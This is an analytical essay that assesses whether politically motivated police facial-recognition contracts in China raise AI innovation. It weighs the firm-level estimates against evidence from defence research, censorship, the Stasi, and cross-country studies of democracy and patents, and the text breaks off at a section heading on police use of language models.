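The gain of 24.0 products from other firms' contracts is more than twice the 10.7 that contracted firms gained from their own, and the commercial gain of 9.8 is nearly twice their 5.1. It is hard to believe that a contract benefits other firms more than the winner.

The estimated gain of 24 products in two years also can't be typical of firms without a government contract, which made an average of 14.6 products over the whole period. A few very productive firms may account for the result. The estimate is imprecise too, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 44.

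Police contracts are unlikely to be the main cause. Beraja and colleagues estimate that it takes about 27 more events of unrest to produce one more police contract. For contracts to be the main cause, that one contract would have to raise the output of every uncontracted firm in the prefecture by 24 products. They also mention that the contracted firms are generally not local, so these firms will often hire engineers away from firms in other prefectures, where this test would miss the loss.

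A more likely explanation is that unrest and AI firms are both common in big, busy cities. The quarter effects account for a national boom in AI, but not for a faster boom in Shenzhen. And if a city has some unrest in most quarters, comparing it before unrest and two years after is little different from comparing earlier quarters with later ones.

The economists also suggest in a footnote that local governments may change other policies after unrest. For example, officials facing protests over lost jobs might offer local companies subsidies or cheap loans. Direct government orders probably explain little of the gain, since government software makes up only 1.4 of the 24.0 additional products. More than half, about 12.8, are software with no clear customer.

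#### Neighbours of contracted firms

The comparison of neighbouring firms is the best of the three tests of whether firms compete for staff, because engineers can change employers most easily within a city. Its estimates are close to zero and look very precise. For commercial software, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 0.04 products per firm to a gain of 0.14.

However, even a small loss per firm could cancel the contracted firm's gain of 5.1 commercial products if enough firms suffered it. At the bottom of the interval, each neighbour loses 0.043 products, so about 120 neighbours would cancel the gain. The data cover about 6,700 firms without a security contract and 344 prefectures, or roughly 20 firms per prefecture. Twenty neighbours would together lose less than one product, so most of the gain would remain. But AI firms cluster, and in a hub with several hundred of them, the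 interval includes both a total loss larger than the gain and a total benefit several times its size.

Hubs are also a problem because some local firm probably wins a police contract in almost every quarter, so there are hardly any quarters without a recent contract to use for comparison. If neighbouring firms had been losing engineers steadily for years, their output would look much the same before and after any one contract.

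#### Companies with the same parent

Sister companies of a contracted firm made 1.4 more commercial products, an estimate more than four times its standard error. Beraja and colleagues treat this as a sign of positive spillovers. But the total number of products did not rise. The three categories of software add up to the total, so the published estimates imply that the number of products with no clear customer fell by about 1.8.

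The sister companies may have moved from general software to software for shops and offices, perhaps using what the contracted subsidiary had learned. That would change the direction of their innovation but not increase it. Or they may have kept making the same software and only described it differently when they registered it, perhaps because the parent company had a new sales strategy.

### Losses outside the data

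All three tests measure effects within a prefecture or a corporate group. The economists say they chose them because these were the important effects they could measure. They also say they could not investigate whether the extra work "imposes costs on AI innovation in directions other than facial recognition", or on fields other than AI.

This is a large gap because facial recognition draws on skills that other fields need. An engineer who can train a neural network to match faces could also work on speech recognition or on robots that sort parcels. If police contracts drew such engineers into facial recognition, the data would include their new facial-recognition software but not the loss of the speech software they would otherwise have written, since the list contains no speech-recognition firms. The more general an engineer's skills are, the more likely the loss is to fall outside the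 data.

### How much the contracts add to the industry

A rough calculation gives a sense of how much the direct gains could matter for the industry. If all 1,095 firms with a security contract gained 5.1 commercial products over two years, the extra output would be

1,095 × 5.1 ≈ 5,600 products.

The average firm in the sample released 2.353 commercial products a quarter. If all 7,837 firms did so for eight quarters, the industry would make

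7,837 × 2.353 × 8 ≈ 147,500 products.

The contracts would then account for about 4 percent of the industry's commercial software.

This estimate assumes that every winner's first contract was politically motivated, which is certainly too generous. Beraja and colleagues' published averages imply about 670 first contracts from security agencies at the prefecture level. If half of these followed above-median unrest, the share would be only about 1 percent. The estimate also assumes that all the gains came in the same two years, although firms won their first contracts over a much longer period.

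Applying the sample average to all firms errs in the other direction. The average comes from 23,697 quarterly observations, about three for each firm on the list, so it can't cover every firm in every quarter. At that average, a firm would make 46 products of all kinds in two years, but firms without a government contract made only 14.6 over the whole period.

The calculation can instead cover the whole period and all software, which avoids using the sample average. The 1,095 winners gained an average of 10.7 products each, or about 11,700 in total. They averaged 22.7 products before their first contract, so with the gain they made at least 36,600. The roughly 6,700 other firms made about 98,000. The contracts therefore account for up to 9 percent of the industry's software. The share could be lower, because this calculation still treats every contract as politically motivated and leaves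 out whatever the winners would have made anyway after the contract.

So a reasonable range is 1 to 9 percent. That is a noticeable contribution, but most Chinese facial-recognition software would exist without politically motivated contracts. Beraja and colleagues agree that Chinese AI innovation does not come mainly from repression.

Losses too small for the tests to detect could cancel a gain of this size. The 5,600 extra commercial products equal 0.8 per firm without a security contract. If each of those firms made 0.8 fewer products over two years because engineers and investors had gone elsewhere, the industry would have gained nothing. None of the three tests would detect such a loss if it were spread evenly across the country, because the quarter effects would absorb it.

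Even without such losses, the industry is too small for a gain of a few percent to raise national output much. Any substantial effect on growth would have to come from other industries using the software or building on the knowledge behind it.

### What military and space research did for other industries

Nobody has measured how police surveillance contracts affect other industries, but economists have studied the effects of military and space research for decades. Judging surveillance spending by those studies probably overstates its benefits, because research budgets pay people to find things out. A firm with a police contract is paid to deliver a working system, and it may or may not learn something new in building it.

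Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet. The internet shows how large a spillover can be, but it is a famous success, so we need studies that also include failures to judge what to expect from an ordinary programme.

#### Private research after defence spending

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, ask whether government research money replaces private research or encourages more of it. They use data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, and on firms in France. Governments may fund industries that are already doing well, so they use predicted changes in defence research spending as an instrument. They assume that military budgets depend more on wars and rivalries than on which industries are thriving.

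Researchers have found that defence research increases both private research and productivity growth. This is the most encouraging result for the claim that surveillance spending can raise innovation in the wider economy, because private firms did more research of their own even though the money had a military purpose.

The industry data also deal with part of the problem in *AI-tocracy*. If one aircraft maker grew only by hiring another's engineers, research in the aircraft industry as a whole would not rise. But aircraft makers could also hire engineers from the car industry, so comparing industries doesn't settle whether the country gained.

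#### Defence and civilian research in the United States

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) study the whole American economy. They collected every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They classified each change by its reason and kept those that did not appear to be a response to the economy. They then followed total factor productivity, which is how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and equipment, for 15 years after each change.

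Civilian research had a large but slow effect on productivity. A budget increase that raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent had no effect on productivity in the first few years, but raised it by about 0.2 percent after 15 years. Other signs of innovation came earlier. The number of researchers rose by up to 0.5 percent after three to eight years, and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1 percent after about ten.

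Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on civilian research at 140 to 210 percent. A simplified version of the calculation divides the percentage rise in output for each 1 percent more civilian research capital, about 0.06, by the size of that capital relative to GDP, about 0.039:

0.06 / 0.039 ≈ 1.5.

By one set of estimates, an extra dollar of civilian research capital adds roughly $1.50 to output each year, and government research accounts for at least a fifth of American productivity growth since the Second World War.

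They find no lasting gain from defence research. In their main specification, productivity rises between two and eight years after a budget increase, but the gain then disappears. Private research also rises after defence spending and later falls back. If the data used by Moretti and colleagues mostly capture the earlier years, that may explain their more favourable conclusion. The Chinese evidence also calls for caution, because *AI-tocracy* follows firms for only two years, and at that point a short-lived gain can look the same as a permanent one.

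Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest two reasons for the difference. Military research is often secret, so other firms can't build on it, whereas agencies such as NASA try to spread what they learn. Military and civilian budgets also fund different work. Up to 32 cents of each extra dollar of civilian spending goes to basic research, while up to 66 cents of each extra military dollar goes to developing and improving products.

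They caution that the negative result for defence rests on imprecise estimates and that the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. They also cite Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), who find that military spending in general raises productivity in the long run because it shifts the government's budget towards research.

#### The Second World War

Wartime evidence suggests that the benefits of applied research can spread too. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for one of the largest programmes of applied research in American history. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) use data on all the inventions it funded. They find that the money set off technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech companies and more jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

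The programme had the narrow purpose of winning the war. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of an earlier draft, reports that the research also produced hubs that fostered later discoveries. Gross and Sampat attribute the long life of these clusters to the advantages of being close together. A place with many electronics engineers attracts electronics companies, which attract more engineers.

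A cluster's growth can still be larger than the national gain, since some of its engineers and companies would otherwise have worked elsewhere. But relocation seems unlikely to explain all of an effect that lasted for decades.

#### The space race

The space race is the closest parallel to the Chinese case because economists have studied its effects beyond the contractors. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) examine American manufacturing before, during and after the race.

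NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at the work, so a simple comparison would credit NASA with strengths those places had before the contracts. To avoid this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA documents on Soviet space technology to work out what getting into space required. They then searched American patents to find the counties and industries that had done such work before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. These places could benefit from the space race, which they had not caused.

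In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the study, Kantor says that employment, output and capital grew by about 35 to 50 percent at the companies that received the money. That is close to the 48.6 percent rise in software at the Chinese firms. Anyone who had studied only the contractors would have concluded that the moon programme was a great success for the economy.

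But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. A dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output. The contractors grew without becoming much more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s. Workers moved to the places with contracts, but Kantor and Whalley find that the migration was not enough to make the national effect differ from the local one.

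Kantor attributes this to the engineers mostly combining existing ideas and developing them faster, without necessarily adding much new knowledge. In an article by his university, Florida State (2026), he says the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were narrower than people assume. Whalley argues that we should judge such a programme by how much we value its mission, which in this case was putting people on the moon. Judging surveillance spending the same way would depend on how much political control is worth, and to whom.

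The result conflicts with part of Fieldhouse and Mertens's study. They count NASA as civilian, and when they use only changes in NASA's budget, national productivity still rises by about 0.2 percent, although more slowly. A comparison between counties could miss gains that spread across the whole country. If space research led to a better alloy that every American factory could buy, for example, productivity would rise in all counties together. National data would include that gain, but they come from one country with a few very large changes in NASA's budget, so it is harder to rule out other causes. I find the county evidence more convincing on whether contracts helped nearby firms, and the national evidence more useful on whether knowledge eventually spread.

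### Whether surveillance has the features that made research spread

**Openness.** A contracted firm can reuse police footage or the algorithm it trained on the footage, but its competitors can't. This exclusive access makes the contract valuable to the winner but does little for other firms. Computer vision is an unusually open field, though, and accounted for nearly a third of the AI papers that researchers posted to arXiv, a public archive, in 2020. Ideas from police projects could spread through such papers, or when engineers change jobs, even if the footage isn't shared.

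Beraja and colleagues say that most of the products they count are small inventions. This work seems closer to the product development that dominates American defence research than to the basic research in civilian budgets. It also resembles Kantor's account of the space race, in which engineers made existing ideas work on a larger scale. Some police projects may have required new knowledge, such as how to find one face among millions in poor light, but the product counts don't distinguish these projects from the others.

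Civilian research in the United States was followed by more doctorates and more researchers, which eases competition for staff in the long run. A surveillance contract might have a similar effect if it led more students to study computer vision. But the contract pays a company to deliver a system rather than a university to train students, and neither study of China measures how many people entered the field.

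The conditions for clusters are better, because facial-recognition firms need similar engineers and benefit from similar suppliers, as did the American electronics companies that gathered after the war. If police contracts were building such clusters, firms near the contract winners should have started to make more software, but the estimated increase is almost exactly zero. This is evidence against a rapid effect, but it covers only two years in China, and the American clusters grew over decades.

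The evidence suggests that large spillovers from police surveillance are possible but not likely. The wartime programme is the best precedent for them, because it was applied work for a government with an urgent purpose. But it was also an enormous research effort, unlike most prefectures' orders for facial-recognition systems.

### How a result about firms became a claim about productivity

Later writing sometimes fails to distinguish contracted firms from other firms. In a short passage on autocracy in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter for a textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) report that firms with government surveillance contracts increased their software production by 48.6 percent. They then say that the cycle of surveillance and innovation "strengthens rather than undermines economic productivity in the AI sector".

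The 48.6 percent figure describes only firms that won a certain kind of contract, so it can't support a claim about the whole AI sector. Across the facial-recognition industry, which is only one part of AI, the same contracts account for perhaps 1 to 9 percent of software, before subtracting any losses among other firms.

The figure also measures output rather than productivity. Suppose a firm makes 48.6 percent more software after hiring 60 percent more engineers. Its output per engineer is then

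1.486 / 1.6 ≈ 0.93

of what it was, a fall of 7 percent. The published estimates in *AI-tocracy* count software and don't compare it with the staff and money that went into making it, so they can't rule this out. NASA's contractors are a real example of firms that grew a great deal while their productivity hardly changed.

Grey and Segerie limit their claim to the AI sector. But they call the cycle "self-sustaining", and nobody has measured whether it is strong enough to sustain itself.

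Some of the ambiguity comes from *AI-tocracy* itself. Its abstract accurately states only that firms without contracts suffer no "detectable" negative spillovers. Its conclusion discusses what the findings mean for "continued frontier innovation and economic development in China", although the paper has evidence only on innovation in one industry.

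## Subtracting what surveillance and repression cost the economy

A government that buys facial recognition to watch for protesters usually also tries to stay in power by censoring the internet, intimidating critics and influencing which subjects researchers study. If these practices make the country less inventive, extra software from a few surveillance firms may not make up for the loss. A claim about innovation in the wider economy therefore has to account for both the gains and the losses.

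The studies of Chinese firms can't measure what surveillance and repression cost the economy. A firm with a police contract uses the same censored internet as a firm without one, so the harm from censorship cancels out when economists compare them. Even a firm that gains from a contract may make less software than it would in an uncensored country.

### Better data against less openness

Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* that authoritarian institutions hold back innovation in general but can help research in deep learning, the method behind modern facial recognition, because surveillance produces very large datasets.

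Censorship can be seen as a tax on information. Researchers can often still find what they need, but it takes them more time or money. In 2013, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for access to the domestic internet and $14.50 for access to the whole web.

Karpa and colleagues also use psychology experiments to argue that being watched makes people less creative. In a 1993 study by Enzle and Anderson, people lost motivation when they believed an observer was evaluating them or checking that they followed the rules, but became more motivated when they were convinced the observer was there to help. This makes a loss of creativity in China less certain, because surveys find that most Chinese citizens don't object to digital surveillance. Universities may be an exception, since students can report their professors through an app and a report can lead to dismissal.

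China's data advantage does not extend to every industry. Karpa and colleagues cite research from 2019 finding that the security services had strong reasons to share data with technology companies, while other officials feared that sharing it would get them into trouble. Chinese researchers working on self-driving cars, speech recognition and robotics often had less or worse data than researchers in America or Europe. So the political system may have kept data from other industries while giving plenty to facial-recognition firms.

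The paper's own evidence is a count of publications from 2015 to 2019. Of the 20 institutions with the most AI papers, 13 were Chinese (the text gives 14, but the table lists 13). Of the 20 with the most applied AI papers in leading science journals, the only Chinese institution was the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This fits the idea that surveillance makes researchers productive but unoriginal. It would equally fit a country whose universities are young and reward staff for publishing many papers. Journals such as *Nature* and *Science* are also a poor guide to computer vision, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

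Karpa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has comprehensively tested their hypothesis about research quality, and they do not determine whether the gain from data is larger than the loss from reduced openness. Their paper is most useful for identifying what to measure.

### What happened when Chinese inventors lost Google

The evidence on censorship is much better because China imposed part of it suddenly, blocking Google and all its services on 1 June 2014. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, used patents filed in the United States to compare inventions from China with similar ones from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where inventors kept access to Google.

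After the block, the average Chinese invention lost about 8 percent of its value, or $57,000, relative to the others. The knowledge was still available through scientific databases and specialist websites, but inventors had lost an easy way to come across it, and their patents began to draw on ideas closer to their own fields. Inventors with many collaborators were less affected, presumably because they could ask them. The effect was larger in fields close to science.

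The block on Google is the more convincing explanation for the fall in average patent value, although other things may have changed in China at the same time. New subsidies, for example, could have lowered the average by encouraging companies to patent minor inventions abroad, but it is harder to see why they would have spared the inventors with many collaborators.

An earlier shock had similar effects. Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in 2010, after refusing to keep censoring results. *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* compares economists in mainland China with those in Hong Kong and Taiwan before and after the withdrawal. Mainland economists published about 28 percent less, and citations to their work fell by about 30 percent. Publications fell by 39.5 percent among the quarter whose earlier work had been cited most, but by only 20 percent among economists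 with foreign co-authors.

These numbers probably overstate the damage in other fields, because economists need no laboratories and so depend on information more than most scientists do. But *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* reports that after Google left China, innovation also fell substantially and persistently at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The fall was greater in regions with their own web filters.

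These losses cover far more of the economy than the gains from police contracts. Politically motivated contracts accounted for perhaps 1 to 9 percent of the software made by facial-recognition firms. Suppose that those firms produce 2 percent of the country's innovation, which is generous. Even at 9 percent, the contracts would raise the national total by

0.02 × 9 = 0.18 percent.

If all inventions lost 8 percent of their value, the loss would be more than 40 times as large. The comparison is crude because one number counts products and the other estimates the value of patents. It is also fair only if the Google block should be attributed to surveillance AI, which is debatable.

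### Informers and trust in East Germany

Surveillance can also harm the economy without any censorship. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied the Stasi, the East German secret police. The Stasi relied mainly on unofficial informers, who kept ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s, about 0.38 percent of the people in an average county were informers engaged in active spying, and the share ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties.

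The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or distrustful, so a simple comparison of counties would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. These counties had the same policies because the central government in Berlin decided almost everything, but they often had different numbers of informers because each Stasi district office chose how heavily to spy.

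The economists compared such pairs. Local conditions might still have affected how many informers a county had, so they used the average share of informers in the rest of its district as an instrument. They also checked the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed, and found that counties that later had more informers had not differed from their neighbours in unemployment, self-employment or voter turnout.

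They then tracked what happened to people after reunification in 1990, based on where each person had lived in 1989. The estimates below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in informers, or about 14 more per 10,000 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower, or about 5 percent |
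| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The loss of income is about what you would expect from 0.6 fewer years of school. Less education seems to be one of the main reasons for the lower income, and Lichter and colleagues link the drop in education to the loss of trust. People who don't trust others may see less point in investing in their future.

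There is less evidence on innovation. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an earlier version of the study, used a different method and also found fewer patents per person in heavily watched counties. The 2019 version does not include patents among its main outcomes. Lower self-employment suggests fewer new companies, but most self-employed people don't invent anything.

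A camera might do less damage than an informer. Someone who learns that a colleague has been reporting on her may stop trusting colleagues, but a camera on a lamp post gives her no reason to suspect the neighbours. Chinese police use informers as well as cameras, though, and they can use camera footage to decide which neighbour to question. The German estimates may also understate the total harm, because they compare heavily watched counties with less heavily watched ones. If the Stasi reduced trust everywhere, the comparison would leave out the loss common to all counties.

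The Stasi did raise productivity by stealing technology. *Fact of the Week* (2020), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes research by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson on East Germany's industrial spies in the West. They estimate that East German productivity in 1989 would have been 10.3 percent lower without the stolen information. This large benefit came from bringing in foreign ideas, not from watching East Germans. West German productivity was still 3.6 times as high.

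### Democracy and patents across countries

Comparing whole countries should capture the combined effect of censorship, fear and political direction, but that effect is hard to isolate because democracies and autocracies differ in many other ways.

Seo and Lee (2024), in *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?*, study American patents granted to inventors from 101 countries between 1997 and 2018, controlling for income, population, trade and research spending. In a count regression, democracies have about 47 percent more patents than otherwise similar autocracies. The difference shrinks to 6 percent when they add country fixed effects, which make the estimate depend on countries that became more or less democratic. Most of the original gap therefore came from lasting differences between countries, which may have little to do with democracy.

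Even the 6 percent estimate is weak evidence about China. It relies on countries that changed their form of government, and China remained an autocracy throughout.

Earlier studies disagree about whether democracy affects innovation. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) found no direct effect on the number, originality or citations of patents in 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues) found a positive effect on patent and trademark applications in 132 countries. Seo and Lee object that Gao and colleagues used a method unsuited to count data, and that Wang and colleagues included applications by foreigners. If a German company applied for a patent in Brazil to protect its sales there, for example, the application would count as Brazilian innovation.

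Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, suggest that the answers conflict because democracy works indirectly. In their data on 121 countries, a change from autocracy to democracy raises patenting by about 5.9 percent through freer information, but they find no significant gain through property rights and other market institutions. This fits the evidence from the Google block. However, their estimate of the *total* effect of democracy is negative, at −0.029 for each point on a 21-point democracy scale (p = 0.087). Over the 12 points they use for a full transition, that implies about 29 percent fewer patents. The estimate is imprecise and surprising, but it means their results can't support the view that democracy raises innovation overall.

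Measures of particular freedoms may be more informative than a label for the whole political system. In *Academic freedom and innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024) estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in academic freedom raises patent applications by 41 percent and citations to those patents by 29 percent. Their data cover 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. Academic freedom often rose and fell along with many other conditions during that period, so the true effect could be much smaller.

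Dividing countries into only democracies and autocracies may be a mistake. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) separate out hybrid regimes, which mix features of both, and find that these have about 20 percent lower GDP per person. A study that counts hybrids as autocracies may therefore attribute their poor results to firmly autocratic governments such as China's. The hybrids' lower GDP would also fit the older theory that rulers have the most reason to block new technology when they are neither safe nor facing strong competition.

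The country studies only weakly support subtracting a fixed "cost of autocracy" from the gains of surveillance firms. The Google studies give a more reliable estimate, but of a narrower cost.

### Costs within the surveillance industry

Surveillance firms also use engineers and money that could have gone elsewhere. The tests for losses among rival firms covered only facial recognition. As an indication of the resources involved, the Chinese camera maker Hikvision reported spending 11.75 billion yuan ($1.65 billion), or 12.7 percent of its revenue, on research and development in 2025.

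Only part of this relates to state surveillance, because Hikvision also sells to factories, shops and foreign customers. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that in 2024 its overseas and newer businesses together earned more than its three main domestic units for the first time. One of those units serves public bodies, and the other two serve companies.

The accounts of SenseTime, one of China's best-known facial-recognition firms, show a similar shift. The table combines figures from Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 29)* (2025), The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* and SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates reported a year later.

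| First half of the year (billion yuan) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1.74 | 2.36 | 2.91 |
| Revenue from computer vision | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Computer vision as a share of revenue | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Profit or loss | −2.48 | −1.49 | +0.62 |

Computer vision sales include software for commercial customers, so surveillance sales to governments must be smaller still. SenseTime's "Smart City" business had almost stopped adding cities by June 2023, when it had 163 as customers, one more than six months before (SenseTime, 2023). The company's recent growth has come from generative AI.

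For years, SenseTime's sales did not cover its costs. It lost about 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 and 1.78 billion in 2025. Its profit in 2026 came partly from a rise in the value of its stakes in other AI companies, and by its own adjusted measure it still lost 386 million yuan. Shareholders' losses aren't necessarily losses to the country, since customers may have got good software cheaply and research can bring benefits later. SenseTime has also spent heavily on language models, so its recent losses are a poor measure of what surveillance costs. But they are a reason not to treat a growing number of products as proof of a healthy business.

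#### Late payment

A government that pays late is in effect borrowing from its supplier. If a firm delivers a system for 100 million yuan and borrows that amount at 6 percent for the two years until it is paid, it pays about 12 million yuan in interest that it could have spent on engineers. Suppliers in China face this risk because many local governments there are deeply in debt.

At the end of 2024, SenseTime had a cash conversion cycle of 228 days, which is roughly the time between paying its suppliers and being paid by its customers. The delay has shortened since. SenseTime (2025) reports collecting 3.2 billion yuan from customers in the first half of 2025, well above its revenue of 2.4 billion, so it was presumably collecting old debts. Li, a commentator on Chinese business, reports that the amount Hikvision's customers owed also fell in 2025, by 7.77 billion yuan, or 19.1 percent, which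 implies that about 33 billion was still outstanding.

None of these totals separates police forces from other customers, so they don't show how much local governments owed. But they do show a gap in the contract data, which record what an agency agreed to pay but not when the firm received the money.

#### American trade restrictions

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department placed 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List because of the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. They included the surveillance companies SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua and Yitu. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology, such as advanced chips, to anyone on the list. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, just before its shares began trading in Hong Kong.

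These restrictions apply to the whole company, not just its police software, so a firm that uses police footage to improve a product for shops may find it harder to buy the chips that product needs. Government work can therefore harm a firm's commercial work through their shared reputation, as well as helping it through the shared data and tools in Beraja and colleagues' firm model.

The contracts in the main Chinese studies date from 2013 to 2019, so most of the gains they measure came before the restrictions could do much harm. The accounts aren't enough to measure that harm. Hikvision has spent more than 10 percent of its revenue on research in each of the past six years, so the restrictions didn't end its research. But some of that money may have gone into replacing American parts, which would keep research spending high without giving customers anything new. Washington has also restricted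 Chinese companies with little connection to surveillance, for military and commercial reasons, so it might have restricted some of the surveillance firms anyway.

### Which costs belong to surveillance AI

China would probably have blocked Google even if nobody had invented facial recognition. Someone who thinks surveillance AI helps the economy can therefore object that critics blame the technology for economic losses it did not cause.

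Defenders and critics of the claim make different comparisons. Defenders compare an autocracy that buys surveillance AI with the same autocracy without it. Censorship exists in both cases, so they only have to count the engineers, the taxes, the late payments, the foreign restrictions and any distrust the cameras cause. Martin Beraja made this comparison when he told Dizikes that authoritarian governments could grow more than they otherwise would. Critics compare the autocracy with a more open country, so they also count the losses from censorship and fear. Karpa and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they ask whether China can overtake the United States.

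Whether surveillance contracts raise innovation in China is a separate question from whether China would innovate more with a free internet. The contracts could make China slightly more innovative even if it remained much less innovative than a free internet would make it.

Defenders can also argue that surveillance AI reduces the other costs. A government that can identify 50 organisers doesn't need to cut off a whole city's internet to stop them. Karpa and colleagues describe surveillance as making repression, censorship and the buying of support more precise and cheaper. If precise repression replaced indiscriminate repression, businesses might benefit in ways that no study of contracted firms would detect.

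The evidence that surveillance replaces other forms of repression is weak. In Xu's study, Chinese counties arrested more activists after they adopted digital surveillance. China also kept Google blocked while its camera network grew. Deep learning has made censorship cheaper, since software now does some of the work that once took thousands of people, and governments may censor more as a result. In East Germany, the Stasi preferred quiet, well-informed methods to open violence, but people in the most heavily watched counties still earned less two decades later.

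A more basic difficulty for the defenders comes from their own theory. *AI-tocracy* proposes that surveillance AI helps the regime survive. If so, it also prolongs the regime's censorship, and the costs of that censorship no longer drop out of the comparison. A simple way to write this is

expected change in output = s₁ × g − (s₁ − s₀) × q × R.

Here s₁ is the chance that the regime is still in power in ten years with surveillance AI, s₀ is the chance without it, and g is the net gain from the surveillance industry while the regime lasts. If the regime falls, q is the chance that a more open government replaces it, and R is how much output would rise if one did. The formula assumes that any successor ends the surveillance programme.

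Suppose that surveillance AI raises the regime's chance of survival from 60 to 70 percent, that the industry adds 0.1 percent to output, and that a more open government would add 5 percent. If q is 30 percent, the expected change is

0.7 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = −0.08 percent.

If q is 10 percent, the result is a gain of 0.02 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer can depend more on what would follow the regime than on what the surveillance firms do. In some countries, surveillance AI may be worth having because it prevents the regime from falling in a way that would wreck the economy for years. But that is an argument for stability, and it would apply even if the firms never developed a commercial product.

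## Checking whether the result holds for newer AI and other countries

The evidence on police contracts covers one technology in one country and stops in 2020. Facial recognition suited the theory unusually well, because the police had street video that firms couldn't easily get elsewhere and shops wanted similar software. Before applying the result to a newer technology or another government, we need to check whether police work in that case also gives firms something they can reuse.

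### Police data and language models

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of writing and computer code. Developers can get most of this text from the public internet. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models on web pages and public datasets that the government doesn't control.

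Police text would add little to such collections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that neighbourhood officials across China filed 2 million reports a day, each 200 tokens long. A year of these reports would come to

2,000,000 × 200 × 365 = 146 billion tokens,

which is about 1 percent of what DeepSeek used. Reports about noisy neighbours and stolen bicycles would also do little to help a model write software. In the firm model from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, the direct effect of government data on this kind of commercial product would be close to zero. Some newer models also learn from video, and street footage might help them more, but people walking past a lamp post are a narrow sample of what a general-purpose model has to understand.

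Language models depend more on computing power than facial recognition does. Firms can use the same data for several products, but a chip processing police video can't train a language model at the same time. So although surveillance supplied facial-recognition firms with scarce data, it competes with language-model developers for scarce computing power.

Chips are especially scarce in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. A government could help by paying for data centres, and Beijing's city government adopted a plan for this in 2024, but such funding doesn't require surveillance.

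### Where the leading Chinese developers came from

DeepSeek got its money and much of its early computing power from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built a large cluster of chips for trading shares. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked on language models as a doctoral student in the United States. Alibaba, which earned most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing, became one of Moonshot's main investors.

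Alibaba is the only one of the three with a substantial history of government work. In 2017 the science ministry chose Alibaba's cloud business to lead in developing "smart city" systems. But an Alibaba Cloud vice president quoted by Cheng and Lim said that companies in these projects were only technical participants and that the government managed and used the data. Even if Alibaba learned a good deal from the city projects, its shopping and cloud businesses could have paid for language models without those projects.

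These companies are now among the leaders. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reports that in early December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led an independent index of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, but the companies built them without the police data that helped facial-recognition firms.

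SenseTime is a better test of whether surveillance work gave firms an advantage in generative AI. It had engineers who knew how to train large neural networks, a big data centre in Shanghai and many existing customers. Yet Cheng and Lim report that little of its technology carried over when it moved from facial recognition towards generative AI and software for cars in 2023. Generative AI has since become its main source of growth, so the earlier business may have helped it survive long enough to switch, though it did not make SenseTime the leader in the new field.

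The surveillance industry may have contributed more through its staff. Yan Junjie was a vice president at SenseTime before he founded MiniMax, which became one of China's better-known developers of language models. A study of SenseTime's own products would miss this benefit. But someone with Yan's skills would probably have found other work in AI if the police had never bought facial recognition, so we can't credit all of MiniMax to surveillance.

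### How Chinese police could use language models

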